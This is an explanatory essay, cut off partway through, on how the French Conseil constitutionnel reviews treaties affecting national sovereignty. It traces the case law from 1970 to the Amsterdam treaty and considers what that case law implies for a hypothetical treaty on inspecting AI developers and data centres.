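# How the French Conseil constitutionnel reviews treaties that affect national sovereignty, and what this means for an AI inspection treaty

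## Article 54 and how France ratifies a treaty

The Conseil constitutionnel ("the Conseil") reviews French statutes and treaties against France's current Constitution, adopted in 1958. Under Article 54 of the Constitution, certain office-holders and groups of parliamentarians can ask the Conseil whether a treaty that France has signed contains a clause contrary to the Constitution. If it does, France must amend the Constitution before ratifying the treaty. One of several reasons a treaty can fail this review is that it affects the "essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty" ("essential conditions").

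That ground would matter for an AI inspection treaty, a treaty under which foreign or international inspectors check that AI developers, chips and data centres keep to agreed limits. The Conseil has never reviewed such a treaty, so how it would rule can only be inferred from the general rules on treaties and from decisions about quite different ones.

If a French president signed an AI inspection treaty, France would not yet have to admit inspectors. A treaty of this kind takes effect only after ratification, which requires several earlier steps.

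### From signature to publication

Only the President, the Prime Minister and the foreign minister can sign for France without special authority. After signature, the foreign ministry's lawyers decide whether Parliament must authorise ratification. They apply Article 53 of the Constitution, which requires authorisation for peace treaties, trade treaties, treaties on international organisation, and treaties that commit state finances, change matters governed by statute, concern the status of persons or transfer territory. France concludes about a hundred agreements a year, and roughly a quarter go to Parliament, according to *Rapport d'information sur la mise en application des lois autorisant la ratification* (Fuchs and Taché, 2026), a review by two members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

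An AI inspection treaty would almost certainly belong to that quarter. A treaty that set up an inspectorate would concern international organisation, and one that made France pay for it would commit state finances. Treaties that change matters of statute include any whose terms touch a subject that the Constitution reserves for statute, or whose rules differ from those in an existing statute. It is hard to see how a treaty could grant a right to enter a company's premises and examine its records without doing one or the other.

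The government then drafts a short bill authorising ratification, gives the other ministries a month to comment, and sends the bill to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises the government on bills. The government must ask for this opinion but doesn't have to follow it. *Le contrôle de constitutionnalité des engagements internationaux* (Tabeau, 2016) explains that the government usually heeds the opinion because a warning from the Conseil d'État is a fair sign that the Conseil constitutionnel will also object.

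In 1996 the Prime Minister asked the Conseil d'État whether France could join the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages. It had no constitutional objection to the parts on schools, media and culture, provided France applied them with some care. It did object to the articles on courts and public authorities, because it thought they created a real right to use a regional language in official dealings, while Article 2 of the Constitution makes French the language of the Republic. The Charter obliged each state to accept some commitments under both of those articles, so France could not leave them out. In 1999 the Conseil constitutionnel reviewed the Charter under Article 54 and also found that it contained clauses contrary to the Constitution.

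A referral to the Conseil fits best at about this point, before Parliament votes. If nobody makes one, or if the Conseil finds no conflict, the bill goes to the two houses, which may authorise or refuse ratification but cannot change the treaty. Once the statute is in force, the President signs the instrument of ratification, the Prime Minister and the foreign minister countersign it, and France deposits it with the state or organisation that keeps the treaty. A treaty with many parties usually enters into force after a set number of ratifications. The UN agreement on biodiversity in the high seas needed sixty and entered into force in January 2026.

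The last step is publication. The treaty binds France towards the other parties once it enters into force, but nobody can rely on it in a French court until a decree has published it in the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette. This delay could matter for an AI inspection treaty, because France might already owe its partners access to a data centre but be unable to enforce the treaty against the company that runs it.

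Once published, a properly ratified treaty ranks above statutes under Article 55, if the other party also applies it. It still ranks below the Constitution. The whole process for treaties that need a statute now takes 23 months on average, down from 38 in 2015, and officials told Fuchs and Taché that 18 would be a reasonable aim. Any constitutional amendment adds to that time.

### What Article 54 does

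Article 54 grew out of the dispute over the European Defence Community, a common army for six states. France signed the treaty in the early 1950s, but the Assemblée nationale refused to go through with it in 1954. While the 1958 Constitution was being prepared, the jurist René Cassin called the new article the unwritten history of that affair. *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle* (Larché, 1992), written for the Sénat (the upper house), describes a bargain between two camps. Treaties would prevail over French statutes, but any treaty that encroached on the Constitution, and above all on French sovereignty, would have to wait for a constitutional amendment.

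The President, the Prime Minister, the president of either house, sixty deputies or sixty senators can refer a treaty to the Conseil constitutionnel. Deputies and senators have had this right only since an amendment of June 1992. The change matters because the four officeholders are often political allies who want the treaty, whereas an opposition party can gather sixty deputies. A treaty on AI inspection would be so contentious that a group of deputies or senators would very likely refer it.

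The Conseil has long accepted referrals of international commitments that are not treaties in the strict sense. It checks whether any clause directly contradicts a provision of the Constitution, infringes the rights and freedoms that the Constitution guarantees, or affects the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty. An AI inspection treaty could fail the second test without affecting sovereignty, for instance if it let inspectors search private premises without a judge's involvement.

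A finding of conflict binds every public authority in France. Parliament may not authorise ratification until an amendment has removed the conflict, and the amendment must be broad enough to cover each clause the Conseil objected to. Larché contrasts this with the Dutch rule, under which two thirds of each house can approve a treaty that departs from the constitution without amending the constitution.

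The Conseil cannot annul a treaty that it finds incompatible with the Constitution, so France remains a signatory and the other signatories can go ahead without it. The government can then seek a constitutional amendment under Article 89, try to renegotiate, or leave the treaty unratified. A treaty can stay unratified for many years. In 2015, sixteen years after the Conseil constitutionnel's decision on the languages Charter, the Conseil d'État gave its opinion on a bill to amend the Constitution so that France could ratify the Charter.

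In the more than thirty years before 1992, the Conseil received three referrals under Article 54 and found no conflict with the constitution in any of them. The Maastricht treaty, which founded the European Union, was the first it found to conflict.

### The texts on the scales

The Constitution of 1958 has no article on how much power France may hand to an international body. The Conseil works from a few short passages, some from the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and the preamble to the 1946 Constitution, which both still have constitutional force. Aloupi sets out the relevant lines in English in *The Conseil Constitutionnel's Jurisprudence on 'Limitations of Sovereignty'*.

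Two of the constitutional provisions concern where power comes from. Article 3 of the 1789 Declaration places sovereignty in the nation and bars any body or individual from exercising authority "that does not expressly emanate from it". Article 3 of the 1958 Constitution gives national sovereignty to the people, who exercise it through their representatives and by referendum. These provisions pose a difficulty for an AI inspection treaty, because an inspector who answers to an agency abroad and orders a French company to open its server room is exercising authority in France. The Conseil has not accepted the general argument that such authority emanates from the nation because the nation's representatives voted to ratify the treaty. That argument would make any treaty constitutional, whatever it contained.

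The other two lines concern France's international relations. In paragraph 14 of the 1946 Preamble, France undertakes to respect the rules of public international law. In paragraph 15 it consents, subject to reciprocity, to "limitations upon its sovereignty necessary to the organization and preservation of peace". Paragraph 15 is the most helpful passage that supporters of an AI inspection treaty could cite, but how far it helps would depend on the treaty's purpose. The wording fits inspections meant to stop an arms race in military AI, while a treaty about the safety of commercial chatbots would be harder to justify as a measure for the preservation of peace.

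Aloupi thinks the Conseil has muddled these texts. The two Articles 3 deal with sovereignty inside France, meaning who holds power there, while paragraph 15 deals with France's independence from other states. In international law, a state that accepts a treaty obligation is using its sovereignty, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, so it makes little sense to speak of "limiting" that sovereignty. Drawing on the international lawyer Jean Combacau, Aloupi would instead ask whether the limits that a treaty places on the state's powers and freedom of action are compatible with its Constitution. This correction is fair but probably changes few results, since on Aloupi's own account the Conseil already answers this question in practice.

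Reciprocity, the condition that the other parties are bound by the treaty and apply it too, appears in both paragraph 15 and Article 55. In paragraph 15, it bears on whether France may accept a limit on its sovereignty at all, so a treaty that opened French data centres to inspection while exempting those of another party would be vulnerable on this ground. Under Article 55, once France has accepted a treaty, it outranks French statutes only as long as the other side applies it.

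The Conseil relied on this second role in 1975 when, in a case about the statute legalising abortion, it declined to check statutes against treaties. It reasoned that a treaty's superiority is "relative and contingent", because it extends only to the treaty's own subject and depends on how the other states behave at a given time, whereas a ruling that a statute is unconstitutional is final. Checking statutes against treaties fell to the ordinary courts. If Parliament later passed a trade-secrets law that obstructed the inspectors, a company or an official would therefore argue in those courts about whether the treaty prevailed, and might well also argue that another party had already refused inspections.

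### What can slip through

Nobody has to refer a treaty. If all five kinds of applicant stay silent, France can ratify a treaty that conflicts with its Constitution.

Parliamentarians can also challenge a treaty indirectly under Article 61, which allows sixty deputies or sixty senators to refer a statute to the Conseil after Parliament has passed it and before it takes effect. This includes the statute authorising a treaty's ratification. The Conseil reviewed a Franco-German convention on mutual assistance in criminal cases this way in 1980, when parliamentarians could not yet use Article 54. Larché pointed out that the Conseil, when reviewing the authorising statute, could also decide that a constitutional amendment had not gone far enough, which would make ratification impossible.

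Both routes can be used only if there is time, and there may be hardly any when an agreement never goes to Parliament. France and the United Kingdom signed their "one in, one out" agreement on Channel crossings on 29 and 30 July 2025. The government published it on 11 August, twelve days after the second signature, without asking Parliament. Migrants' rights groups challenged the decree that published it. The Conseil d'État ruled on 30 December, and its judgment, *Association Groupe d'information et de soutien des immigré.e.s et autres* (2025), sets out what a court can do at that stage.

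The judges can check whether Article 53 required a statute. If it did and none was passed, the treaty is not properly ratified and does not gain the rank that Article 55 confers. They will not review whether the treaty complies with the Constitution. The groups had argued that the agreement required a statute and that it violated the Constitution. The court rejected the first argument because the agreement neither touched a matter reserved for statute nor departed from an existing statute, and it refused to consider the second.

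The agreement lets British officials accompany people whom the United Kingdom returns to France. The groups argued that this allowed foreign agents to use physical force on French soil, which would require a statute. The court answered that the text gives those officials no such power. On that reasoning, the mere presence of foreign officials does not oblige the government to go to Parliament. An AI inspection treaty would still need a statute for the other reasons already given, but the ruling suggests that French judges look at what foreign officials may do to people. The same question arises in the Conseil's own decisions.

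After ratification, a treaty is largely beyond constitutional review. Judges can still examine the French decrees that put it into effect, but a treaty that nobody referred to the Conseil constitutionnel in time continues to prevail over French statutes, even if it conflicts with the Constitution.

Another weakness is that parliamentarians may not see the Conseil d'État's legal advice. Since 2015 governments have published its opinions on most bills, but not on bills authorising ratification. Unless the government chooses to release it, such an opinion stays confidential for 25 years, so one on an AI inspection treaty submitted in 2027 would become available in 2052. Sixty deputies considering whether to refer the treaty would have to decide without the best independent legal analysis of it.

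In May 2026, the Assemblée nationale's law committee examined a bill to make publication compulsory. The bill exempted treaties to avoid interfering with foreign relations, and the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi organique* (2026) found no constitutional obstacle to the exemption. In *Amendement n° CL2* (2026), Balage El Mariky, Amirshahi and colleagues proposed removing the exemption. They argued that publication can hardly disturb negotiations, which are over by the time a ratification bill reaches Parliament, and that treaties need a statute precisely because they touch essential matters.

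Florent Boudié, the bill's sponsor and the chair of the committee, answered that Parliament cannot amend a treaty anyway and already has enough information. *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique* (Boudié, 2026) lists the documents that go with a treaty bill, including the history of the negotiations and an analysis of the treaty's effects on French law. But the government supplies that analysis after it has signed the treaty. Secrecy is easier to defend when a treaty has many parties, since other states may still be making up their minds and publishing France's doubts could give them a reason to wait. According to its minutes, the Assemblée nationale committee rejected the proposal on 13 May and adopted the bill with the exception in place.

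## 1970 to 1991: from forbidden transfers to essential conditions

The Conseil first referred to the "essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty" in 1970, in its first case under Article 54. The phrase does not appear in the Constitution, and the Conseil used it almost in passing. For the next twenty years, the notion of essential conditions competed with the idea that France may limit its sovereignty by treaty but may not transfer it. The Conseil found no conflict with the Constitution in any of the four main decisions of this period, so the guidance these decisions offer for a future treaty is in the Conseil's reasons for allowing each text.

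### 1970: who may set a tax

In 1970 the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, had six members and were funded largely by contributions from their governments. On 21 April 1970 the Communities' Council, in which the governments sit, decided to replace these contributions with the Communities' own revenue from farm levies, customs duties on imports from outside, and value added tax (VAT) at a rate of up to 1%. A treaty signed in Luxembourg the next day gave the European Assembly, now the European Parliament, its first right to amend the budget.

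The French government saw no constitutional problem, but the deputy Jean Foyer did, because Article 34 of the Constitution reserves the base, rate and collection of taxes for statute and the Communities would now help set a tax. He proposed amending the Constitution so that France could accept both texts as an exception to Article 54. But Article 54 calls for an amendment only after the Conseil has found a conflict, so the Prime Minister referred both texts to the Conseil on 11 June, and it ruled on 19 June.

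The Conseil constitutionnel's minutes, *Séance du 19 juin 1970* (1970), record a disagreement among its members. Pierre Chatenet, who presented the case, argued that the new income merely carried out the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which had provided for it and left each state to adopt it under its own constitutional rules. Marcel Waline thought France would lose control of its VAT rules and had to amend the Constitution first. François Luchaire agreed that handing a tax base to an international body was serious, but thought the 1946 Preamble allowed it, since every treaty involves giving up some sovereignty and the Preamble allows this for the sake of peace. René Cassin thought France had made the sacrifice in 1957 and could hardly reopen the matter now, but he added that this reasoning should not serve as a precedent for military matters or criminal law.

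Chatenet's view won by seven votes to one, with Waline against and Luchaire abstaining. In decision 70-39 DC the Conseil constitutionnel (1970) held that the Luxembourg treaty only rearranged powers among the Communities' own bodies, and that it was reciprocal because it took effect only once every state had ratified it. The Communities' decision on new income applied a treaty already in force, and Parliament still had to approve it by statute. The Conseil added that this decision could not affect the essential conditions by its nature or its importance.

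Chatenet told the other members he had wanted to show that the measure was technical and set no principle. The phrase therefore began as a supporting remark, and the minutes record no attempt to define it, though it can now require France to amend its Constitution. The words "nature" and "importance" still suggest asking what kind of power a treaty affects and how much of it.

The president of the Conseil, Gaston Palewski, had a tactical reason for approving the texts. If the Conseil approved them, it could review the next measure too, whereas a general constitutional amendment might let every Community act into French law automatically.

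### 1976: limitations, but no transfers

On 20 September 1976 the Council of the European Communities decided that voters would elect the European Assembly directly. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing referred the decision to the Conseil on 3 December. Judging from the Conseil's answers, the worry was that an elected assembly would embody a sovereignty of its own and take powers from the French Parliament.

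The Conseil constitutionnel (1976) began decision 76-71 DC by stating that paragraph 15 of the 1946 Preamble allows France to limit its sovereignty, but that nothing in the Constitution authorises "transfers of all or part of national sovereignty" to any international organisation. Taken literally, this rule forbids even small transfers and transfers for good causes.

The Conseil then found that direct elections transferred no sovereignty. The act changed how the Assembly's members were chosen but not the Assembly's powers, and members would still represent the separate peoples of the member states. Under Article 3 of the Constitution, only representatives elected within the institutions of the Republic take part in exercising national sovereignty. The European Assembly is not one of those institutions, so electing it directly took nothing away from the French Parliament. Giving the Assembly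 more power would require a new treaty, which could also come before the Conseil.

The government and Parliament wrote this warning into law. Under the statute that approved direct elections, whose text is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation des dispositions annexées à la décision* (1977), new powers for the European Assembly have no effect in France unless France has approved them and, where the 1976 decision calls for it, has amended the Constitution first. Even so, the government got the bill through the Assemblée nationale only by using Article 49 of the Constitution, under which a bill passes without a vote unless deputies bring the government down.

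The rule was hard to reconcile with existing practice from the start. In 1976 the Communities already set customs duties and made regulations that bound French citizens directly. If a "part" of sovereignty meant any power to decide, France had been breaking the rule for years, and the Conseil had not explained any narrower meaning.

### 1985: three duties of the state

France abolished the death penalty by statute in 1981. In 1983 it signed Protocol 6 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to abolish the death penalty except for acts committed in wartime or when war is imminent. A later majority in Parliament could have repealed the statute but not a treaty, and opponents complained that the protocol would permanently remove part of criminal law from French control. President François Mitterrand referred the protocol to the Conseil in April 1985.

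Decision 85-188 DC, of 22 May 1985, contains only three paragraphs of reasoning. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (Bosson, 1985), a report to the Sénat, reprints the decision in full. The Conseil first noted that the protocol has a wartime exception and that a state can withdraw from (denounce) it under Article 65 of the Convention. It then held that the protocol was compatible with the state's duty to secure respect for the institutions of the Republic, the continuity of the nation's life and the rights and freedoms of citizens. It therefore concluded that the protocol did not affect the essential conditions.

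That last step began to define the phrase. A treaty affects the essential conditions if it prevents the state from doing one of these three things. The test concerns what the state can still do after ratification, not whether a power has moved to someone else. The decision mentions neither limitations nor transfers, although Bosson told the Sénat that the decision followed the Conseil's established distinction between the two.

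Bosson was less sure that France could really withdraw. No state had ever denounced a protocol separately from the Convention, and specialists disagreed on whether a state could. Two ministers had told the Assemblée nationale that this was possible. Bosson was inclined to agree, but thought any withdrawal would be politically and morally difficult, and in a second report a month later called it hard even to imagine. A later Sénat report records the view that the protocol had made abolition almost irreversible.

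So the Conseil seems to have given weight to a legal right to leave, whether or not France was ever likely to use it. This would help the drafters of an AI inspection treaty, since a withdrawal clause is easy to write. Leaving one out can mean that France has to amend its constitution before ratifying, as the Conseil required in 2005 for a United Nations protocol against the death penalty that has no such clause.

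It remained unclear whether a President could restore the death penalty under Article 16 of the Constitution, which grants emergency powers when the nation faces a grave and immediate threat. France had entered a reservation to protect those powers when it ratified the Convention in 1974, but Protocol 6 forbids reservations. Bosson found that lawyers disagreed and that the decision did not settle the question. An AI inspection treaty without reservations would raise much the same question about a President who wanted to keep inspectors out during a war.

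### 1991: foreign police on French soil

The Schengen convention of 1990 removed checks on people at the borders between France, Germany and the Benelux countries. It also let police officers from one state follow a suspect into another and created a shared police database. Schengen is the closest of the four cases to an inspection treaty because the Conseil had to decide what foreign officials may do in France.

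Pierre Mazeaud, a deputy who later became president of the Conseil, led the opposition. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1991) for 3 June, he first tried to have the approval bill thrown out as unconstitutional. The attempt failed, and on 28 June he and 63 other deputies referred the statute to the Conseil under Article 61. The Conseil constitutionnel (1991) rejected all their arguments in decision 91-294 DC of 25 July.

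The deputies built their main attack, on open borders, around the three duties from 1985. They argued that without border checks the state could no longer be sure where its authority ended, control immigration or keep people safe. The Conseil took the duties one at a time:

- **Institutions.** Crossing a border without a check does not abolish or move the border, which still marks where French authority ends.
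- **Continuity of national life.** The convention left French nationality law alone. It also moved the checks to the outer borders and harmonised them, and France had a veto over changes to the common visa rules.
- **Rights and freedoms.** A state could bring back border checks for a limited time when public order or national security required it, and it kept all its police powers inside its territory.

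The Conseil gave much the same answer to the separate complaint that open borders transferred sovereignty to whichever state first let a foreigner in. It found no transfer, because France could reinstate border checks and had kept its police powers.

The convention let foreign officers into France in two situations. The first was cross-border observation, in which officers watching a suspect for a judicial investigation at home continue after the suspect enters France. Normally France must first have agreed to a request for legal assistance. In urgent cases involving listed offences, the officers may cross without prior agreement, but they must stop as soon as France tells them to, and after five hours at the latest. The Conseil held that because of these limits, observation did not affect the essential conditions.

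Cross-border pursuit was the harder case because it never depended on prior consent. Officers could chase someone into France whom they had caught committing a listed offence or who had escaped from custody. They could do so only if they had no time to warn the French authorities or if French police could not arrive in time to take over. The deputies objected that foreign police would be doing police work in France with no French oversight and no limit of time or distance.

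The Conseil answered that pursuit was neither general nor discretionary. It applied only to particularly serious offences that the police had witnessed, or to people fleeing the justice of their own country. The pursuing officers could not apprehend the suspect (*interpellation*) or enter homes or places closed to the public, and they had to respect the French rules that protect individual liberty and the rights of the defence. For these reasons the Conseil found that pursuit involved no transfer of sovereignty.

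France set some of these limits itself. The convention let each state declare, when it signed, how neighbouring police could carry out a pursuit on its territory, and the Conseil counted the French declaration in the treaty's favour. A government worried about an AI inspection treaty could likewise negotiate a clause letting each party set the terms of inspections on its own soil, and then set its own terms before any referral to the Conseil.

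The ban on entering closed places would be the hardest limit for an AI inspection treaty to copy, because a data centre is a closed place and an inspector can learn only a limited amount from outside. A right of entry would not necessarily be unconstitutional. The Conseil gave the ban as one of several reasons for upholding pursuit and never said that the result would have been different without it. Still, a treaty that allowed entry without French consent would lose that argument in its favour. The drafters could instead follow the model of observation, which would require French agreement to each visit and let France end it on request. But a state with something to hide could then refuse, which is the situation that inspections are supposed to deal with.

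Three smaller points in the decision would also bear on an inspection treaty. The first concerns the body that runs it. Schengen's executive committee gave every state a seat and decided by unanimity. The deputies had not complained about it, but the Conseil examined it anyway because no court could review its decisions. The Conseil accepted the committee because its decisions had no direct effect in France. French authorities would have to carry them out, and French courts could review what the authorities did. This reasoning would not cover an AI inspectorate that could order a company to shut down a training run, with immediate legal force.

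The deputies feared that the shared database would threaten personal freedom. The Conseil pointed to the convention's many safeguards, in particular the rule that states could use each type of record only for its stated purpose. An AI inspection treaty would presumably need a similar rule for the logs and staff records that inspectors collect from AI companies.

The deputies also objected that the convention had no withdrawal clause, which in their view amounted to abandoning sovereignty. The Conseil held that the lack of such a clause could not be an abandonment of sovereignty "in itself", because the parties could change the convention only by common agreement, each had to approve any change under its own rules, and the arrangement was reciprocal. In 1985, by contrast, the Conseil had treated the possibility of withdrawal as a reason to find a treaty constitutional. The difference may lie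 in the subject matter, but the Conseil did not explain it.

### Why the line between limitation and transfer was unstable

The 1991 decision shows the problem most clearly. The Conseil asked whether observation affected the essential conditions and whether pursuit transferred sovereignty, largely because the deputies had framed their complaints that way. It answered both questions by listing what the foreign officers could not do. If the deputies had swapped the two labels, both results would very likely have been the same.

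The same clause can usually be described as either a limit on sovereignty or a transfer of it. Under the VAT rules of 1970, for example, letting the Communities define the tax base limits the French Parliament's freedom and also gives the Communities a power that Parliament used to have. Waline wanted a constitutional amendment because of what France would lose. Luchaire also saw the loss but thought the Preamble permitted it. The 1976 distinction between limits and transfers would not have settled their disagreement, because it includes no rule for deciding when a limit is large enough to be a transfer.

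Critics can add that the idea of transferring sovereignty is confused. Aloupi's objection to the idea of "limiting" sovereignty also applies to transferring it. A state can hand over only powers to decide particular matters, and it can hand over many of them and remain sovereign. On this view, the 1976 rule forbids something that treaties don't do and leaves open the important question of how many powers, and of what kind, France can give up.

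There is still a decent case for the distinction between limitations and transfers. It follows the text, since paragraph 15 mentions only limitations. It is also practical. Bosson quotes the Prime Minister, who replied to written questions in 1983 that France concludes several hundred agreements a year, all of which limit its sovereignty to some degree. If every limitation required an amendment, France could hardly conclude treaties at all. A strict rule on transfers also means that the largest steps must go through the amendment procedure, where they are debated openly.

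A refusal from the Conseil is also not final, as Georges Vedel, a former member, argued in a commentary on the Schengen decision (reprinted in Hourquebie's *Droit constitutionnel*). He wrote that judges do not govern, because the people or their representatives can always override them by amending the Constitution. Vedel was defending constitutional review in general, but his argument also helps the case for a strict rule on transfers.

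These are good reasons for a strict rule on some treaties, but weaker reasons for this particular rule, which had very little effect on the Conseil's decisions. The Conseil had not yet formulated it in 1970. It announced the rule in 1976 but found nothing that violated it, left it out in 1985, and in 1991 used it only to answer the deputies. In 1992, the Maastricht treaty proposed to move powers over money and visas to European institutions, which nobody could plausibly call a mere limitation. The Conseil then replaced the distinction between limitations and transfers with the question of whether a transfer of powers affects the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty.

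## 1992 and 1997: the Maastricht and Amsterdam treaties

The twelve members of the European Communities signed the Maastricht treaty on 7 February 1992. It created the European Union and committed nearly all of them to a single currency. President Mitterrand referred it to the Conseil on 11 March, and the Conseil ruled in *Decision no. 92-308 DC of 9 April 1992* that France had to amend the Constitution before it could ratify. Five years later the Conseil applied the same reasoning to the Amsterdam treaty. The public minutes of that later sitting record what the members thought the 1992 test meant.

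### The rule of 1992

The Conseil started from the passages on sovereignty in the 1789 Declaration, the 1946 Preamble and Article 3. It added Article 53, which mentions treaties "relating to international organisation" and so implies that France can conclude them. It held that France may, subject to reciprocity, help to create or develop a permanent international organisation that has legal personality and makes decisions using powers its members have transferred to it. But if a treaty contains a clause contrary to the Constitution, or affects the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty, France must amend the Constitution before ratifying the treaty.

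In 1976 the Conseil had written that nothing authorised transfers of sovereignty. It now wrote about transfers of powers and did not mention the old rule. The international lawyer Alain Pellet (1998) welcomed the change, for much the same reason as Aloupi later did. Louis Favoreu, a professor of constitutional law, was less impressed. He told the Sénat's law committee (hearings reprinted in Larché) that the new line between ordinary transfers and transfers affecting the essential conditions practically coincided with the old line between limitations and transfers of sovereignty.

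Favoreu was probably right about where the limit on transfers lies, but the default changed in 1992. Since then, a transfer has been allowed unless there is a reason why it goes too far.

The 1992 wording covers organisations, so it would apply to an AI inspection treaty that set up an agency. A treaty that only let one state's officials inspect another state's data centres would create no organisation, and the French government would have to rely on the Schengen decision of 1991 instead.

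Much of the Maastricht treaty amended older treaties that France had already ratified. The Conseil held that the older treaties bind France, under the international rule that states must keep their agreements, and that it would read the new treaty in light of them. It does not review the older treaties themselves. Roland Dumas, who was foreign minister in 1992 and president of the Conseil by 1997, called this an absolute "constitutional immunity". If negotiators added AI inspections to a treaty that France had already joined, the Conseil would therefore review only the new provisions.

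### Reciprocity, rights and peace

Under its Article R, the Maastricht treaty would take effect only after the last signatory had deposited its ratification. As in 1970, this was enough for the Conseil to find the treaty reciprocal. The test covers only how a treaty takes effect, not whether the other states go on complying. Georges Vedel told the Sénat committee that the treaty needed no separate rule on compliance, because the Community's own court could rule against a state that broke its obligations. In 1997 Michel Ameller, a member of the Conseil, complained that its method gave reciprocity too little attention.

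An AI inspection treaty could copy Article R of the Maastricht Treaty and take effect only once every signatory has ratified it, but then any one signatory could block it. The 1992 decision leaves open whether the more usual rule, under which a treaty takes effect after a set number of ratifications, would satisfy the reciprocity condition.

On rights, the Conseil relied on a clause committing the Union to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, and on individuals' ability to enforce it in the Community's court and in national courts. A company or engineer who objected to an AI inspectorate's search of their files would also need a court to hear the challenge. The inspection treaty would have to create one or leave the inspectorate's acts open to challenge in French courts.

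The Conseil also did not ask whether the limits on sovereignty were necessary for peace, as paragraph 15 of the Preamble requires, even though it used that paragraph to support a treaty about money, visas and voting. As far as Pellet could tell, it had never examined that condition. The former prime minister Michel Debré had protested in 1985 that he could not see what abolishing the death penalty had to do with peace. In 1997 a member of the Conseil, Yves Guéna, objected to citing the Preamble at all, arguing that peace was the business of the United Nations and not of the European Union, but he was outvoted eight to one. Paragraph 15 would therefore probably be less of an obstacle to a treaty on the safety of commercial AI systems than its wording suggests.

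### Two elections, two answers

The Maastricht treaty gave citizens of any member state who lived in another the right to vote and stand there in municipal elections and in elections to the European Parliament. The Communities' Council of ministers would settle the details later and could allow exceptions. The Conseil held that it could already review whether the principle conflicted with the Constitution, before those details were settled. Similarly, if an AI inspection treaty left its access rules to be settled later, in an annex or by the agency's governing board, that would not protect an unconstitutional principle from review.

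The municipal vote failed because it conflicted with several articles of the Constitution read together. The Sénat represents local authorities, so the voters who elect it must come from those authorities, and the choice of municipal councillors therefore influences who sits in the Sénat. As a house of Parliament, the Sénat takes part in exercising national sovereignty. Article 3 reserves that to French nationals, so only they may elect municipal councillors or serve as one. The Conseil did not need to assess the importance of municipal councils, because a treaty that conflicts with the text of the Constitution can fail however little power it transfers.

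According to Larché, the French government had itself asked for the clause and had not negotiated an exception for France, although Britain and Denmark had obtained exceptions.

The Conseil accepted that the same foreign nationals could vote for the European Parliament. Article 3 reserves the vote for French nationals only in elections that the Constitution provides for, and the European Parliament exists under treaties. The Conseil repeated its 1976 view that this assembly is not one of the institutions of the French Republic, and added that it has no general law-making power. Favoreu had doubts about this too, since the European Parliament represents the peoples of the member states and there is no single European people.

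An AI inspectorate would also be outside the institutions of the Republic. By the same reasoning, a foreign director or foreign inspectors would not breach Article 3 just by holding their posts. Any conflict would have to come from the powers the treaty gave them.

### The single currency

The Maastricht treaty provided for monetary union in three stages. In the first, states would coordinate their economic policies closely. The second, from 1 January 1994, would prohibit overdrafts to finance public deficits, set up procedures against excessive deficits, and require states to begin making their central banks independent. The Conseil objected to none of these obligations, though they were heavy.

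The third stage would begin by 1 January 1999. The new European Central Bank and the national central banks would run a single monetary policy for all the members that qualified. Only the European Central Bank could authorise banknotes, and it would approve the volume of coins. The Council of ministers would irrevocably fix the rates at which national currencies converted into the new one. The Conseil held that a member state would lose its own powers in a field where the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty are at stake. (The Conseil's English translation says only "vital to the exercise of national sovereignty", but the French uses the standard phrase.) France therefore could not join the monetary union under the Constitution as it stood.

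The finding did not depend on the voting rule. Setting the conversion rates required a unanimous decision, so France could have refused them. Dumas later explained to the other members of the Conseil that unanimity does not help when a state permanently gives up an entire field.

Jacques de Larosière, the governor of the Banque de France, told the Sénat committee that France had little monetary freedom left in practice, because capital moved freely and the government wanted stable prices and a nearly fixed exchange rate. But France still had the legal power to leave the European exchange-rate system whenever it chose, and the Conseil ruled on the loss of that power. The 1992 decision suggests that the Conseil would give little weight to a similar argument that supporters of an AI inspection treaty might make, that France has little control to lose because it depends on foreign chips and models.

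The difference between the second and third stages is more useful to them. The Conseil accepted rules that barred France from certain actions, but objected when another body would make decisions in France's place. A limit on computing power written into the treaty looks more like the ban on overdrafts. If an agency could lower the limit year by year without French consent, the treaty would look more like the single currency, at least if the Conseil regarded computing as a field that touches sovereignty.

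### Visas

Under the new Article 100c, the Council of ministers would decide which countries' nationals needed a visa to enter the Community. It would decide unanimously until the end of 1995, and from 1 January 1996 by qualified majority, a weighted vote that France could lose.

The Conseil accepted the first period, including an exception to the unanimity rule. If an emergency in some country threatened to cause a sudden inflow of people, the Council of ministers could impose a visa requirement by qualified majority for up to six months. Any extension had to follow the ordinary procedure. The Conseil accepted the exception because the measures were urgent and their effects temporary.

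The Conseil rejected majority voting from 1996 because giving up unanimity *could* affect the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty. It did not require proof that France would be outvoted on anything important. The treaty required the Commission, the Community's executive, to examine any state's request that it make a proposal, and left states responsible for public order and internal security, but the Conseil held that neither safeguard was enough. In 1991 it had given great weight to the police powers France kept under Schengen, but Schengen also gave France a veto over changes to the common visa rules.

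The emergency clause is worth copying in an AI inspection treaty. A majority of the agency's board could order an urgent inspection or pause a training run for a few months, while anything longer would require unanimity. The analogy is limited, because requiring a visa is much milder than entering a company's premises or stopping its work.

### Amsterdam: a vote to change the voting rule

The Amsterdam treaty of 2 October 1997 moved asylum, immigration and border checks into the Community's ordinary system, where its institutions could make binding law. Until then, governments had mostly dealt with these subjects by agreement among themselves. On 4 December President Jacques Chirac and Prime Minister Lionel Jospin, who came from opposing parties, referred the treaty to the Conseil in a single letter, the first time a president and prime minister had done so together. According to the Conseil's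 minutes, *Séance du 31 décembre 1997* (1997), Dumas thought they wanted to remove any constitutional obstacle at once, rather than risk parliamentarians referring the ratification statute later in a less calm atmosphere.

France had amended its Constitution in June 1992 to allow Maastricht, but the amendment covered only monetary union and rules on crossing external borders, and only on the terms of that treaty. The Conseil therefore had to decide whether Amsterdam transferred other powers, or the same powers on new terms, and found that it did both.

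For five years the Council of ministers would decide unanimously, and any member state could propose a measure. After that, only the Commission could make proposals, and the Council could vote unanimously to switch to qualified majority voting and "codecision", a procedure that allows the European Parliament to amend and block laws. For the procedures for issuing short-stay visas and the rules on a uniform visa, the switch would happen automatically after five years.

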